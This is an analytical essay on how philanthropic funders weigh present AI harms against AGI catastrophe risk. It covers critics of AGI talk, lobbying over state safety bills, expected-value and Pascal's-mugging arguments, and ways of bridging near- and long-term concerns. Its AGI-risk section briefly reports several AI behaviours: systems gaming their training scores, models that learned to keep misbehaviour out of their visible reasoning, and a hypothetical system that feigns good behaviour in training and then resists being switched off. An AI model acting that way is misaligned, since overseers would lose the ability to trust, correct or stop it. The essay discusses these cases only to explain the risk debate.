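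### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

Critics of the AI industry go further and argue that attention to AGI does harm. In their view, a grant for work on superintelligence helps the companies it is meant to restrain, because it supports their claims about their products.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, makes this case most fully in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. The chapter *The AGI Mythology* starts with how companies raise money. Their repeated claim that AGI is close is central to their pitch to investors, whose money pays for more data and computing power. Only a handful of companies can supply these at the largest scale, so the promise of AGI helps to keep those companies dominant, whether or not AGI arrives. AI Now cites the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which reportedly defined AGI as AI that can make $100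 billion in profits.

AI Now argues that once people believe AGI could solve almost any problem, they can treat it as a priority over everything else. Its example is Eric Schmidt, who dismissed the climate costs of data centres because he thought people were too badly organised to solve climate change anyway and AGI had the best chance of doing it. If AGI also seems inevitable, because one company will build it if another does not, governments have an excuse not to regulate the systems already affecting their citizens, and may even help their own companies win the race to build it.

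AI Now says that warnings of existential risk often have the same effect as the promises. Calling a system dangerous enough to end humanity also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, while AI Now considers today's systems flawed. Warnings encourage the idea of an arms race in which the United States must keep dangerous tools from China, and they reduce the debate to whether AI should go faster or slower. People with practical knowledge also lose influence. Nurses may know how AI affects patient care, and parents may object to facial recognition in schools, but neither group has an obvious place in a debate about machines more capable than any human.

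Gebru and Torres trace the goal of building AGI to a set of beliefs they call TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements from transhumanism to longtermism. They argue that these beliefs have roots in Anglo-American eugenics and that discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper from Gebru's institute, DAIR, they say that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps their makers "to evade accountability".

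Among funders, the European AI & Society Fund comes closest to this position. It observes that Anthropic "supercharged its valuation" while warning that its Mythos model could upend economic and security systems, and that Elon Musk became a trillionaire by selling investors a mission to spread consciousness to the stars. The fund supported research by Rootcause, which found that industry representatives dominate media coverage of AI and that the usual framings mostly serve industry. But the fund lists three other beliefs as obstacles for its grantees: that regulation stifles innovation, that AI is inevitable progress, and that AI can "solve" national security. None of these is a warning about AGI, and people who fear AGI campaign against at least the first two.

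Siegel Endowment objects to a similar story, in which AI is inevitable and too complex for ordinary people to shape. The Associated Press' *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence with $500 million* (October 2025) described Humanity AI's aim as loosening wealthy developers' hold over the technology. These funders object to who controls the story. AI Now and Gebru go further and object to the subject of AGI itself, but the funders' statements don't show that they share this view.

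The funders and these critics are connected, though. Humanity AI's first announcement covered $18 million, of which $8 million went to twelve organisations, including AI Now and Gebru's institute, and the rest was for the later open call. The grants cannot have prompted the arguments, since both publications came out before the coalition started. But some of its members, including Ford and MacArthur, had helped fund Gebru's institute in 2021. An applicant reading Humanity AI's list of grantees could reasonably conclude that its members find this criticism persuasive, although none has adopted it as policy.

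Much of this can be true even if AGI risk is real. A vaccine company gains when people fear a virus, but the virus may still be deadly. Where an idea came from tells us little about whether it is right, so a reader could accept everything that Gebru and Torres say about eugenics and still worry about losing control of a system that nobody understands. Their main target is people who want to build AGI, whereas some donors who fear it, such as the Future of Life Institute, do not want it built. To show that funding such groups serves industry, a critic would need evidence that companies benefit from what those groups ask for.

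State and federal bills are a good place to look for that evidence because companies have to say which rules they want. If warnings about catastrophe produced the laws companies wanted, companies should have welcomed bills based on those warnings. In 2025 and early 2026 they mostly did not, and they disagreed with one another.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it three weeks later. OpenAI did not endorse it and instead asked California to treat developers as compliant if they already followed comparable federal or European arrangements. The Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, two industry lobbying groups, opposed the bill.

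New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, and it became the centre of an election fight. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed a political committee called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. The committee first targeted Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the act. Meta also set up political committees to support candidates friendly to the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards.

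Large technology companies also supported an attempt in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban. It would have stopped state laws on biased hiring software as well as laws on catastrophic risks. Since the companies that supported it were resisting both kinds of regulation, it is hard to see how they were using one to distract from the other.

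Anthropic's behaviour is the critics' best evidence. The company warns loudly about future AI, and it backed a law that required little change from it because it already carried out the main duties voluntarily. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. AI Now, whose politics are far from his, made almost the same accusation. But the warnings did not win Anthropic much favour from the government Sacks worked for. The Associated Press reported in March 2026 that the Trump administration had retaliated against Anthropic for refusing to allow unrestricted military use of its technology. The same report said that AI companies had secured favourable policies from Trump, who had also issued an executive order to curtail state rules on AI.

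These events support AI Now's claim about investment better than its claim about legislation. Talk of powerful future systems does seem to attract investment, and Anthropic's valuation grew as its warnings did, though nobody can say how much of that growth came from the warnings rather than from sales. The evidence on legislation is mostly against the critics' claim, because most of the industry's political money went to defeating people who took catastrophic risk seriously. A foundation that funded bills on catastrophic risk would have been working against that money.

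The other part of the criticism is about attention. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, in Tech Policy Press, argues that the 2023 statement on extinction helps keep people focused on the future instead of the "messy present". Researchers have run experiments to test this claim about how readers and politicians respond to such warnings.

### Institutions that later risks would need

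A funder concerned about future risks might also choose to fund work on present harms. In June 2023, shortly after the extinction statement, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Safeguarding AI* argued that the best way to prepare for possible existential risks is to start regulating the harms "right in front of us". The centre thought that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, created immediate risks, including easier cyberattacks, personalised fraud and more convincing disinformation, which industry, officials, academics and civil society should address urgently. It did not think the models were themselves a superintelligent threat.

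One argument for funding only present harms is that governments learn to regulate AI by doing it. An agency that has to enforce a rule on credit-scoring software must hire people who can read technical documents, get the legal right to see those documents, and defend its decisions in court when companies appeal. If a more dangerous system appears later, the government will already have an experienced agency and won't have to build one in a crisis, against companies that have had years to prepare.

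MacArthur's staff describe their work in terms that fit this case, though they do not offer it as an argument about AGI. In *Oversight to Advance a People-Centered Future with AI*, Sears and Castleberry recall that when the foundation set its first strategy for supporting the field in 2020, the people doing the work did not see themselves as belonging to a field. Sears and Castleberry now see an ecosystem that is "emerging, if fragile", and want to pay for evaluation, auditing and accountability. Eric Sears, who directs the programme, had earlier connected this work to more advanced AI in *Navigating the Rise of Advanced AI with Governance*, where he wrote that chatbots such as ChatGPT had set off a new wave of "fear, hype, and promise" and called on foundations and civil society to support work on governing the technology.

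Omidyar Network's new chief executive, Michele Jawando, made a similar point when the Trump administration retaliated against Anthropic. She told the Associated Press that the safe use of AI should not depend on one company's principles, and that the problem was that "we don't have a public governance framework". Such a framework would matter at least as much to someone who feared AGI as to a union.

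Some of the work on present harms would clearly carry over to AGI risk. Whistleblower protection covers an engineer who finds that a model discriminates as well as one who finds that it deceives its testers. A court that has learned to weigh evidence about one algorithm will be quicker with the next. Duties to report incidents and powers to demand documents are also much the same, whatever went wrong.

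Other parts of the work on present harms would not carry over to risks from the most capable models. To audit hiring software, an auditor compares thousands of past decisions and looks for unfair differences between groups. This works only when the harm has happened many times on a small scale. It is little use for a failure that could happen once, because the auditor would have to examine what a model might do in circumstances no one has seen. These risks may also call for agreements between states, protection against foreign spies and control over the supply of advanced chips, and a consumer regulator would learn none of this from regulating credit scores.

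The case also depends on how soon AGI arrives, because agencies take years to set up and laws then take years to pass through the courts. Practice on lesser systems would be excellent preparation if AGI were thirty years away, but if it were three years away, most of that practice would come too late and it would be better to build the special institutions at once. Defenders can answer that institutions designed for a technology that does not exist yet may have the wrong powers, whereas an agency already handling cases can correct its mistakes as it goes.

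Of the five reasons, this one is closest to the view of people who fear AGI, since it assumes that the later risk is worth preparing for. It is therefore a much better argument for funding present harms first than for funding only present harms. A foundation that accepted it would have a reason to prefer the grants most likely to help with later risks, such as those for a general right to inspect AI systems, over equally good grants that solve one problem and have no later use.

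## The case for funding AGI risk

Experience with today's systems would help a regulator deal with later ones, but donors who fund work on AGI doubt it would be enough. They think a mistake with a far more capable system could kill billions of people or leave humanity permanently powerless. In their view, the rules and expertise that might prevent this take years to build, and companies and governments have little reason to pay for them early. A few private donors fund much of the work, and the largest wants others to join.

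### A mistake that nobody could correct

Society can often repair a present harm, at least in part. If faulty software cuts off a family's benefits, a court can order the agency to pay the missed benefits, and other agencies can learn from the ruling. A man who spends two years in prison because of a false facial recognition match cannot get the time back, but the police can stop using the software before someone else is wrongly imprisoned.

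People could not learn from an existential catastrophe in this way. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* defines it as a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which covers extinction and any collapse from which people never recover. People therefore have to work on preventing one without ever having seen one.

Shulman and Thornley also explain how AGI might cause a catastrophe. Developers train an AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to score higher, and systems often find ways to score well that nobody intended. One program learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. Researchers trained another to reach a coin at the right end of a video-game level, and when they moved the coin, the program kept heading right. These failures did little harm because people could switch the systems off. A much more capable system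 with the wrong goal might work out that it could not achieve that goal if people switched it off, behave well during training, and resist only once it was strong enough to win.

Nobody has seen the whole sequence happen, and some researchers think it never will. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on socially useful careers, calls the argument "strong but not decisive" in its guide *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. It still thinks power-seeking AI may be the most pressing problem in the world, because so much would be lost if the argument is right.

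### Work with no customer

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, started ten years ago on the premise that AI would probably transform the world within decades. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) acknowledges that the premise was speculative then. A donor who had waited for proof would have missed those ten years of building expertise. GovAI is a favourable example, though, because an organisation whose speculative premise had turned out wrong would probably no longer be publishing annual reports.

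Governments have also taken up some work that private donors paid for. Coefficient Giving supported Redwood Research, which develops ways to control an AI system even if it tries to get round its developers. The British government's AI Security Institute now works on the same problem. Coefficient Giving also paid for Cybench, a set of hacking tests from Percy Liang's group at Stanford. Evaluators now use them on the most capable models before release.

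Cari Tuna gave the general argument in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview for Stanford's philanthropy research centre, PACS. Governments have to justify their decisions to voters and companies answer to shareholders, but a donor can back research that might take decades to succeed. She said that companies have extremely strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable and no comparable reasons to make it safe. She also regrets that her organisation, after identifying lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019, waited for more data while lead went on damaging children's brains.

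The Stanford economist Charles Jones described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off, in an interview for the university's business school (Gilson, 2026). Each company expects the others to race whatever it does, and thinks it may be more careful than they are, so it races too. A company that spent more on preventing a catastrophe would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with everyone, including its competitors.

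One objection is that companies want their products to obey their customers, since nobody would buy a cleaning robot that tried to overpower its owner. 80,000 Hours replies that a system able to hide its goals could pass for a good product until it was too late. The market does pay for some safety work, however. Theorem, which makes tools for checking code written by AI, began as a nonprofit with Coefficient Giving's support and is now a startup.

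Policy work has no such prospect, because nobody can sell a draft law. A lawsuit for people who have lost their benefits has no paying customer either, so this part of the argument justifies philanthropy in general and does not favour work on AGI risk over work on present harms.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Coefficient Giving compares such different problems by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* argues that donors usually pick a cause for personal reasons and then work carefully within it, although the choice of cause matters more than anything they do afterwards. Cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about a hundred times as much research money. If the two diseases are otherwise alike, an extra dollar will probably do more good against tuberculosis.

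The careers charity gives each criterion a number. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls importance "scale" and defines it as the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Tractability, or "solvability", is the share of the problem that people would expect to solve by doubling the resources spent on it. Neglectedness depends on how much people spend on it now. Put together, the three give the good that an extra dollar does:

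good per extra dollar = scale × share solved by doubling the spending ÷ present spending

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1,000 trillion. The expected loss, which is the scale of the problem, is $10 trillion. The table shows how the value of an extra dollar changes with the other two numbers. All the numbers are invented.

| Present spending | Share of the risk removed by doubling it | Good done per extra dollar |
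|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | $100 |
| $10 billion | 1% | $10 |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | $10 |
| $1 billion | 0.01% | $1 |

Donors can find out roughly how much others spend, but they can only estimate the share of the risk that more spending would remove. 80,000 Hours says this factor, solvability, is typically the hardest of the three to score because it requires predictions. Its solvability scale runs from 100% of the problem down to 0.01%. In the example, lowering solvability from 1% to 0.01% turns an excellent grant into one that barely pays for itself. The charity calls its estimates of one extra worker's impact "extremely approximate" and recommends using the scores only to compare problems.

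It gives two other warnings that matter for AGI. First, neglect is a reason to fund a problem only if others neglect it for bad reasons. Many donors may have looked at AGI and concluded that they could do nothing about it. If they were right, its neglect is no reason to fund it. Second, people can make a problem look more pressing by defining it narrowly. "Loss of control over AGI" will seem far more neglected than "harm from AI", but so will "unfair tenant screening", so a fair comparison would use equally narrow definitions.

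Over the past decade Coefficient Giving has given more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability. Its stated reasons are unrelated to AI. It found tractability hard to judge over several years, and its early support for campaigns to allow more housing preceded changes in New York and California that had once looked out of reach. A critic might still say that the change reduces the weight of the test on which AGI work does worst. But when Stanford PACS asked Tuna what separates a speculative bet from "a pure leap of faith", she pointed to tractability. She looks for a credible plan, people with the right expertise and the possibility of gradual progress.

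### The comparison with climate change

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving asked other donors to join it in funding AI safety and security. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that donors gave about $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. These figures imply that AI safety and security received about $450 million to $750 million.

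The comparison shows that the field was small, but not how much money either cause should get. A donor who thinks AGI is centuries away might consider a twentieth of climate giving far too much. The field also seems small by headcount. 80,000 Hours guesses that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, about as many as work for one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy.

Spending has since risen quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). It expects to commit more than $1 billion this year, including $352 million already committed in August alone. If climate giving is still between $9 billion and $15 billion, the ratio of climate to AI safety giving would be less than 15 to 1, even before counting other AI safety donors. *2025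 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts Coefficient Giving's spending on all causes in 2025 at just over $1 billion, so AI safety is likely to get about as much from it this year as all its causes, including AI, got last year.

Coefficient Giving now says that staff time is the main limit on its work, and that the field has more promising projects than people to do them. This weakens the argument that the field lacks money. Coefficient Giving still argues for giving soon, because organisations need time to hire and plan. Some of its money goes into higher salaries and new organisations, which may bring more people in. But a foundation that gave another $10 million now might only compete for the same researchers.

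Most of the reasons Coefficient Giving gave in 2025 for other donors to fund this work concern who the donors are, so they would still apply if its existing donors gave more. Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, prefers not to fund some promising work, including that of certain conservative policy groups. Advocates also do better with donors who suit their politics and region, so a group in Brussels benefits from European money. Many grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from one source, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give an additional dollar.

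Coefficient Giving also admits to blind spots. It was slow to see that better AI was making technical safety research more worthwhile, and it was glad that a smaller fund had already moved into the area. For all these reasons, it says it can usually offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as the next grant Good Ventures would make. It gives no calculation for this figure, and it advises donors, so it has an interest in attracting more of them.

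The argument about who gives the grants applies well to the foundations that leave AGI out, because a civil-rights group that will not take money from a technology fortune could still take it from Ford or MacArthur.

### Tuna's answer on bias

Critics objected to Coefficient Giving's priorities long before its budget grew this large. TIME's *Cari Tuna* (2024), a profile for the magazine's list of influential people in AI, reported that its grants had drawn scrutiny for targeting extreme dangers, such as AI that helps terrorists, over current harms such as bias. By then it had given away $3 billion, about $400 million of it for AI. Tuna replied by email that "Today's AI biases foreshadow tomorrow's critical risks" and that she was proud to support research into how AI systems work and how to make them reliable.

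She did not explain the connection further, but she may have meant that the two problems have the same origin. Developers can train a hiring program without knowing that it has learned to mark down women, and they might not know what an AGI had learned either. Research into how models work inside could help with both.

This argument defends research grants better than policy grants, because the organisation's call for AI governance proposals excluded work on bias unless it was also relevant to global catastrophe. The argument can also support funding work on bias. If today's biases foreshadow worse problems, the people fighting biased systems are already working on an early form of those problems and have a claim to some of the money.

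### A lawsuit and a policy grant

Advocates of work on AGI often argue from expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a foundation has $1 million and two applicants who each want all of it. One is a group of lawyers that wants to challenge a company whose software is about to cost 20,000 people $1,000 each. The lawyers have a 30% chance of winning. The total loss would be $20 million, so the grant is worth 30% of that, or $6 million.

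The other applicant is a policy institute that wants to work on a law to prevent an AI catastrophe. The catastrophe would again cost $10^15, so the grant has to lower its probability by six in a billion to be worth $6 million (0.000000006 × $10^15 = $6 million).

$10^15 is a low estimate of the cost of human extinction. American officials value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules, so $10^15 represents 100 million deaths. The lives of eight billion people would be worth 80 times as much, and reducing the probability of extinction by less than one in ten billion would be enough for the institute's grant to match the lawsuit. Governments of poorer countries use lower values, but even with a value ten times lower, the required reduction would still be tiny.

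In the first row of the table above, $1 million would lower the probability by 100 in a billion, about 17 times the six in a billion the institute needs to match the lawsuit. In the last row, it would lower the probability by one in a billion, and the lawsuit would be six times as good. The foundation therefore has to decide which row is closer to the truth.

The foundation could not find out by making the grant, because if the risk was 1% before, it would be 0.9999994% afterwards. Shulman and Thornley suggest imagining a huge set of worlds that match everything people know about their own. The grant would prevent a catastrophe in one of every 167 million of them. The foundation can see only one world, so it would have the same trouble judging the grant as with the state bill on safety plans. The lawyers, by contrast, will win or lose within a few years, and after 20 such cases the foundation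 can check whether 30% was a reasonable estimate.

Tuna defends speculative grants as parts of a portfolio, in which one major success would make up for many failures. Her examples are the research behind the contraceptive pill and the Green Revolution, which greatly raised harvests in poor countries. Both once looked risky too. But donors could see those successes, whereas nobody will see a catastrophe that a grant prevented.

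The foundation may not know whether the grant lowers the risk or raises it. A weak law could reassure the public without making anyone safer, or move development to a country with fewer rules. If the grant will change the risk by 100 in a billion, but the foundation is only 60% sure the change will be downward, the expected reduction falls to 20 in a billion, worth $20 million. At 53% it is six in a billion, worth $6 million, the same as the lawsuit. At 45% the grant would do $10 million of expected harm. The choice between the grant and the lawsuit depends on whether the chance that the grant helps is 52% or 54%, and nobody can judge a new law that precisely.

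The lawyers could also lose the lawsuit, and the ruling might then protect other companies that use similar software. The foundation would know this had happened, though, and the damage would be limited to that kind of case.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment about the danger of always following expected value. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a huge reward. You do not believe him, so he makes the reward bigger. If you care only about expected value, a large enough promised reward will outweigh your doubts, and you will hand over the wallet.

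*Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* reports the objection that funding work to reduce AI risk is a case of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else. The risk is unproven, and the stakes can include the lives of everyone now alive and all the value that people might one day create across many galaxies. If a foundation accepted such stakes, they would decide every choice it made. Anyone claiming a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving that future would rank above lawyers, tenants and malaria clinics, and the foundation could not use expected value to tell a serious applicant from a fantasist.

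Ignoring very small probabilities is an obvious remedy that also causes problems, because a large risk can be the sum of many small ones, and many people may each be able to reduce it only slightly. If a million donors could each remove a millionth of the risk, and each ignored so small an effect, the whole risk would remain. People also take small risks seriously in ordinary life, as aviation safety rules show.

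It is also hard to say when someone who follows expected value should stop accepting worse odds for a larger payoff. Most people would give up the certainty of saving a thousand lives for a 99% chance of saving a million, and might then accept slightly worse odds of saving a billion. Each trade looks sensible, but anyone who makes enough of them will almost certainly save nobody. Philosophers disagree about which trade to refuse.

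Defenders of AGI funding mostly avoid this problem by denying that the chance of disaster is tiny. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from AGI at 10% over a century, an estimate Shulman and Thornley use. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. 80,000 Hours notes that two well-known sceptics, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, still put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%, and compares this to boarding a plane with a one-in-a-hundred chance of crashing.

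These numbers are opinions, though later forecasts and incidents have given people more to base them on. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative they use, and mention that answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly when the researchers reworded the questions slightly. But the true figure could be far lower than 1% and still be much higher than the mugger's.

Shulman and Thornley also leave future generations out of their calculation. They accept that arguments about trillions of future people go too far. A government that followed those arguments would cut pensions and medical care to build underground refuges for a minute reduction in risk, and voters would throw it out. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the kind governments use for road safety, already supports spending much more to reduce the risk than governments now do.

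They estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying within ten years in a global catastrophe caused by nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They list measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and that they think would lower the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, and discount heavily because the benefit comes later. On these assumptions, the measures are worth $646 billion.

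Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar result for AI alone. In his simplest calculation, the share of income that a country should spend on prevention, divided by the share it keeps for consumption, equals the product of three numbers:

effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

If spending 1% more on reducing the risk would cut it by about 0.01% of its size, the risk of extinction over the next two decades is 1%, and an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 times a year's consumption, then a country should spend about 1.8% of its income on reducing the risk. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Even without counting any benefit to future generations, the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, in most of them,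 and the average was above 8%.

In about a third of the simulations, however, the best amount to spend was zero. Jones told Gilson that in these cases either the risk was negligible or the spending did not reduce it. His result depends on an assumption about how well prevention works, and he has no data to test it because no country has tried prevention on such a scale.

The reply that the risk is not tiny therefore covers only part of the problem. The probability of the disaster may be 1% or 10%, but the probability that a particular grant prevents it is still minute. Shulman and Thornley's figures give a rough idea of its size. If $400 billion lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, then $1 million lowers it by 2.5 in a billion on average. With their preferred estimate of 0.5 points, the average is 12.5 in a billion. The six in a billion that the policy institute needs is between the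 two. But most of the $400 billion would go to vaccines, protective equipment and disease monitoring, and at most about $10 billion to AI, so the average is weak evidence about the effect of a law on AI.

Defenders can answer that almost all work on large problems is like this. One donor to a climate campaign does not measurably change the temperature, yet the campaign as a whole may matter. This seems right to the extent that the campaign's overall effect is clear. Scientists know that burning less coal reduces warming, but AI experts disagree about which measures would make a catastrophe less likely.

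### Not knowing which way a grant will push

Philosophers use the word "cluelessness" for situations in which people cannot tell whether an action's overall effects will be good or bad. Some of this ignorance is harmless. Any grant might cause a car accident by sending someone to a meeting, but it might just as easily prevent one, so the foundation can treat the two possibilities as cancelling out. The difficult cases have serious reasons on each side and no good way to weigh them. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* gives an example from animal welfare. Better conditions on farms help animals now, but they may also make people more comfortable eating meat and so prolong the industry.

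Training that looks like a safety measure can make the danger from AI harder to see. Many models reason in ordinary language before they act, so developers can read their plans. Researchers at OpenAI tried training models not to think about misbehaving. 80,000 Hours reports that the models still misbehaved but learned to keep it out of their written reasoning.

The largest example may be one of Coefficient Giving's own grants. TIME reports that the organisation gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. OpenAI later released ChatGPT and is now one of the main companies trying to build AGI. The grant may have made OpenAI more careful, or it may have helped to start the race that Jones describes, and Coefficient Giving cannot observe what would have happened without it.

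One response is to choose projects that should help no matter which experts are right. Shulman and Thornley argue that experts on nuclear weapons disagree about what particular policies would do, but can broadly agree that the subject deserves more investigation and money. For AI, this would mean paying for public data, tests of dangerous abilities and people in government who understand the technology, all of which Coefficient Giving funds. Even these grants carry some risk, since a test that measures how well a model can hack also shows its developer what to improve, but they are easier to defend than a grant for a single untried law.

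Defenders also point out that every grant has some unknown effects. The lawsuit might bankrupt a careful company and leave the market to a careless one, and a foundation that waited until it understood every consequence would never give any money away. But if the lawyers win, 20,000 people keep $1,000 each, and that part of the result is certain to be good. The policy grant has no such certain benefit, because its whole value depends on an effect that could be good or bad. A foundation could first spend part of the money asking the law's most capable opponents how it might fail, then decide whether to spend the rest.

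## The case against dividing AI risks into present and future

Several scholars think present and future AI risks are connected, and that the same rules could often reduce both. They reject the assumption that a lawsuit over faulty software helps only with present risks and a grant for a law on AI catastrophe helps only with future ones. If they are right, a foundation that funds work on only one kind of risk will miss some good projects.

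Objections to dividing AI risks this way predate ChatGPT. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) described a dispute between "presentists", who wanted more attention for near-term AI, and "futurists", who wanted more for long-term AI. He thought it was more useful to distinguish people who develop AI for intellectual reasons from people who care about its effects on society. Baum suggested that the second group could work together on the attitudes of AI researchers, on safer designs and on policy for both periods.

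Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that people concerned with near-term and long-term risks could benefit from each other's work. Policies adopted and partnerships formed now could affect how advanced AI turns out, so those who worry about the distant future should care about them. People who work on privacy or bias could use forecasts and contingency plans from those who study long-term risks.

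### Four distinctions instead of one

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate questions:

- capabilities: is the AI system like today's, or much more advanced?
- impacts: do the effects come soon, or much later?
- certainty: how well do people understand the problem?
- extremity: do harms of every size matter, or mainly the largest?

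Each answer is a matter of degree, and a problem can be near on one question and far on another. The placements in this table are rough, and all are debatable.

| Problem | AI system | When the harm comes | Certainty | Possible size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased tenant screening | Today's | Now | Well documented | Many separate families |
| Gradual loss of privacy as a social norm | Today's | Over decades | Uncertain | Whole societies |
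| Terrorist use of a chatbot to design a germ | Today's, or a little better | Possibly soon | Uncertain | Millions of deaths |
| Job losses in poor countries when AI does most remote work | Much more advanced | Soon after the advance | Uncertain | Whole countries |
| Loss of control over AGI | Much more advanced | Unknown | Disputed | Everyone |

Only tenant screening and loss of control over AGI fit the usual labels of present and future risk. Prunkl and Whittlestone write that researchers who assume today's AI has only immediate effects may neglect subjects such as changing privacy norms. They focused most of their own work on these later effects of fairly ordinary systems because few others studied them.

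The table shows that "speculative" and "AGI" are different reasons for a foundation to refuse a project. A foundation that refused everything speculative would also refuse the privacy study. A foundation could instead fund only work on today's systems and still pay for research on chatbots and bioweapons.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also think the labels make people misread one another. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, and cited a survey in which few experts expected it soon. He was answering warnings from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had not claimed that it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

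Foundations that leave out AGI could also have different, unstated reasons for doing so. One might think AGI is far off, another might doubt that grants would help, and a third might feel a special duty to the worst-off people alive today. Faster progress in AI would give the first foundation a reason to change its mind, but not the third.

### Lessons from risk management

In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) borrowed an approach from companies, which routinely deal with very different risks at once. Writing soon after the 2023 statement on extinction had divided AI experts, they suggested that both sides place each risk on a grid by likelihood and damage. In their tentative version, runaway AI that ends humanity is unlikely but would do enormous damage, while discrimination is almost certain and does less damage overall.

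The effort spent on each risk should match the level of that risk, and the responses should fit together. Sætra and Danaher compare this to a chemical company that has to both prevent spills this year and prepare for a time when its carbon-heavy business may no longer be viable. One executive may raise the spills and another the future of the business, but a competent board would plan for both.

Putting a risk on the grid does not commit anyone to act on it. A company can reduce a risk, pass it to someone else, stop the activity that causes it, or tolerate it. A critic of AGI funding could therefore accept that extinction is possible and argue for tolerating the risk for now.

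The grid gives the two sides a common vocabulary, but they would still disagree about where to put AGI on it, and Sætra and Danaher call their own placements hypothetical. The comparison with a company also fits society better than it fits a single foundation. A chemical company bears both of its risks and cannot leave one to a competitor, whereas a foundation can leave AGI to other donors. The argument therefore implies that somebody must look for risks that no funder covers, but not that every funder must cover everything.

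### Catastrophe by accumulation

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further and argues that present harms could themselves add up to an existential catastrophe. Most writers on the subject imagine a sudden disaster, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Toby Ord, for example, has described an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission does much harm.

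She illustrates it with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Hackers break in through household devices, and democracies spy on their citizens much as dictatorships do. Automation has destroyed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

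One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a crisis in one region can quickly spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This is a good reason to think a collapse could be global, but a weaker reason to think it would be permanent.

The story is a thought experiment, and she gives no probability for it. She says researchers still need to simulate how such harms interact and find out when they become dangerous. The attack in the story is itself an extreme event, so the smaller harms don't cause the catastrophe alone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. A world with failing markets and power grids might not be able to keep building better AI.

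*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could lose control of their society without any attack. Employers and governments gradually replace people with AI because they are under pressure to do so. A state funded by taxes on AI profits then has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. The loss of control could be permanent even if every AI system did exactly what its designers intended, so technical alignment work would not be enough. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for preventing this outcome.

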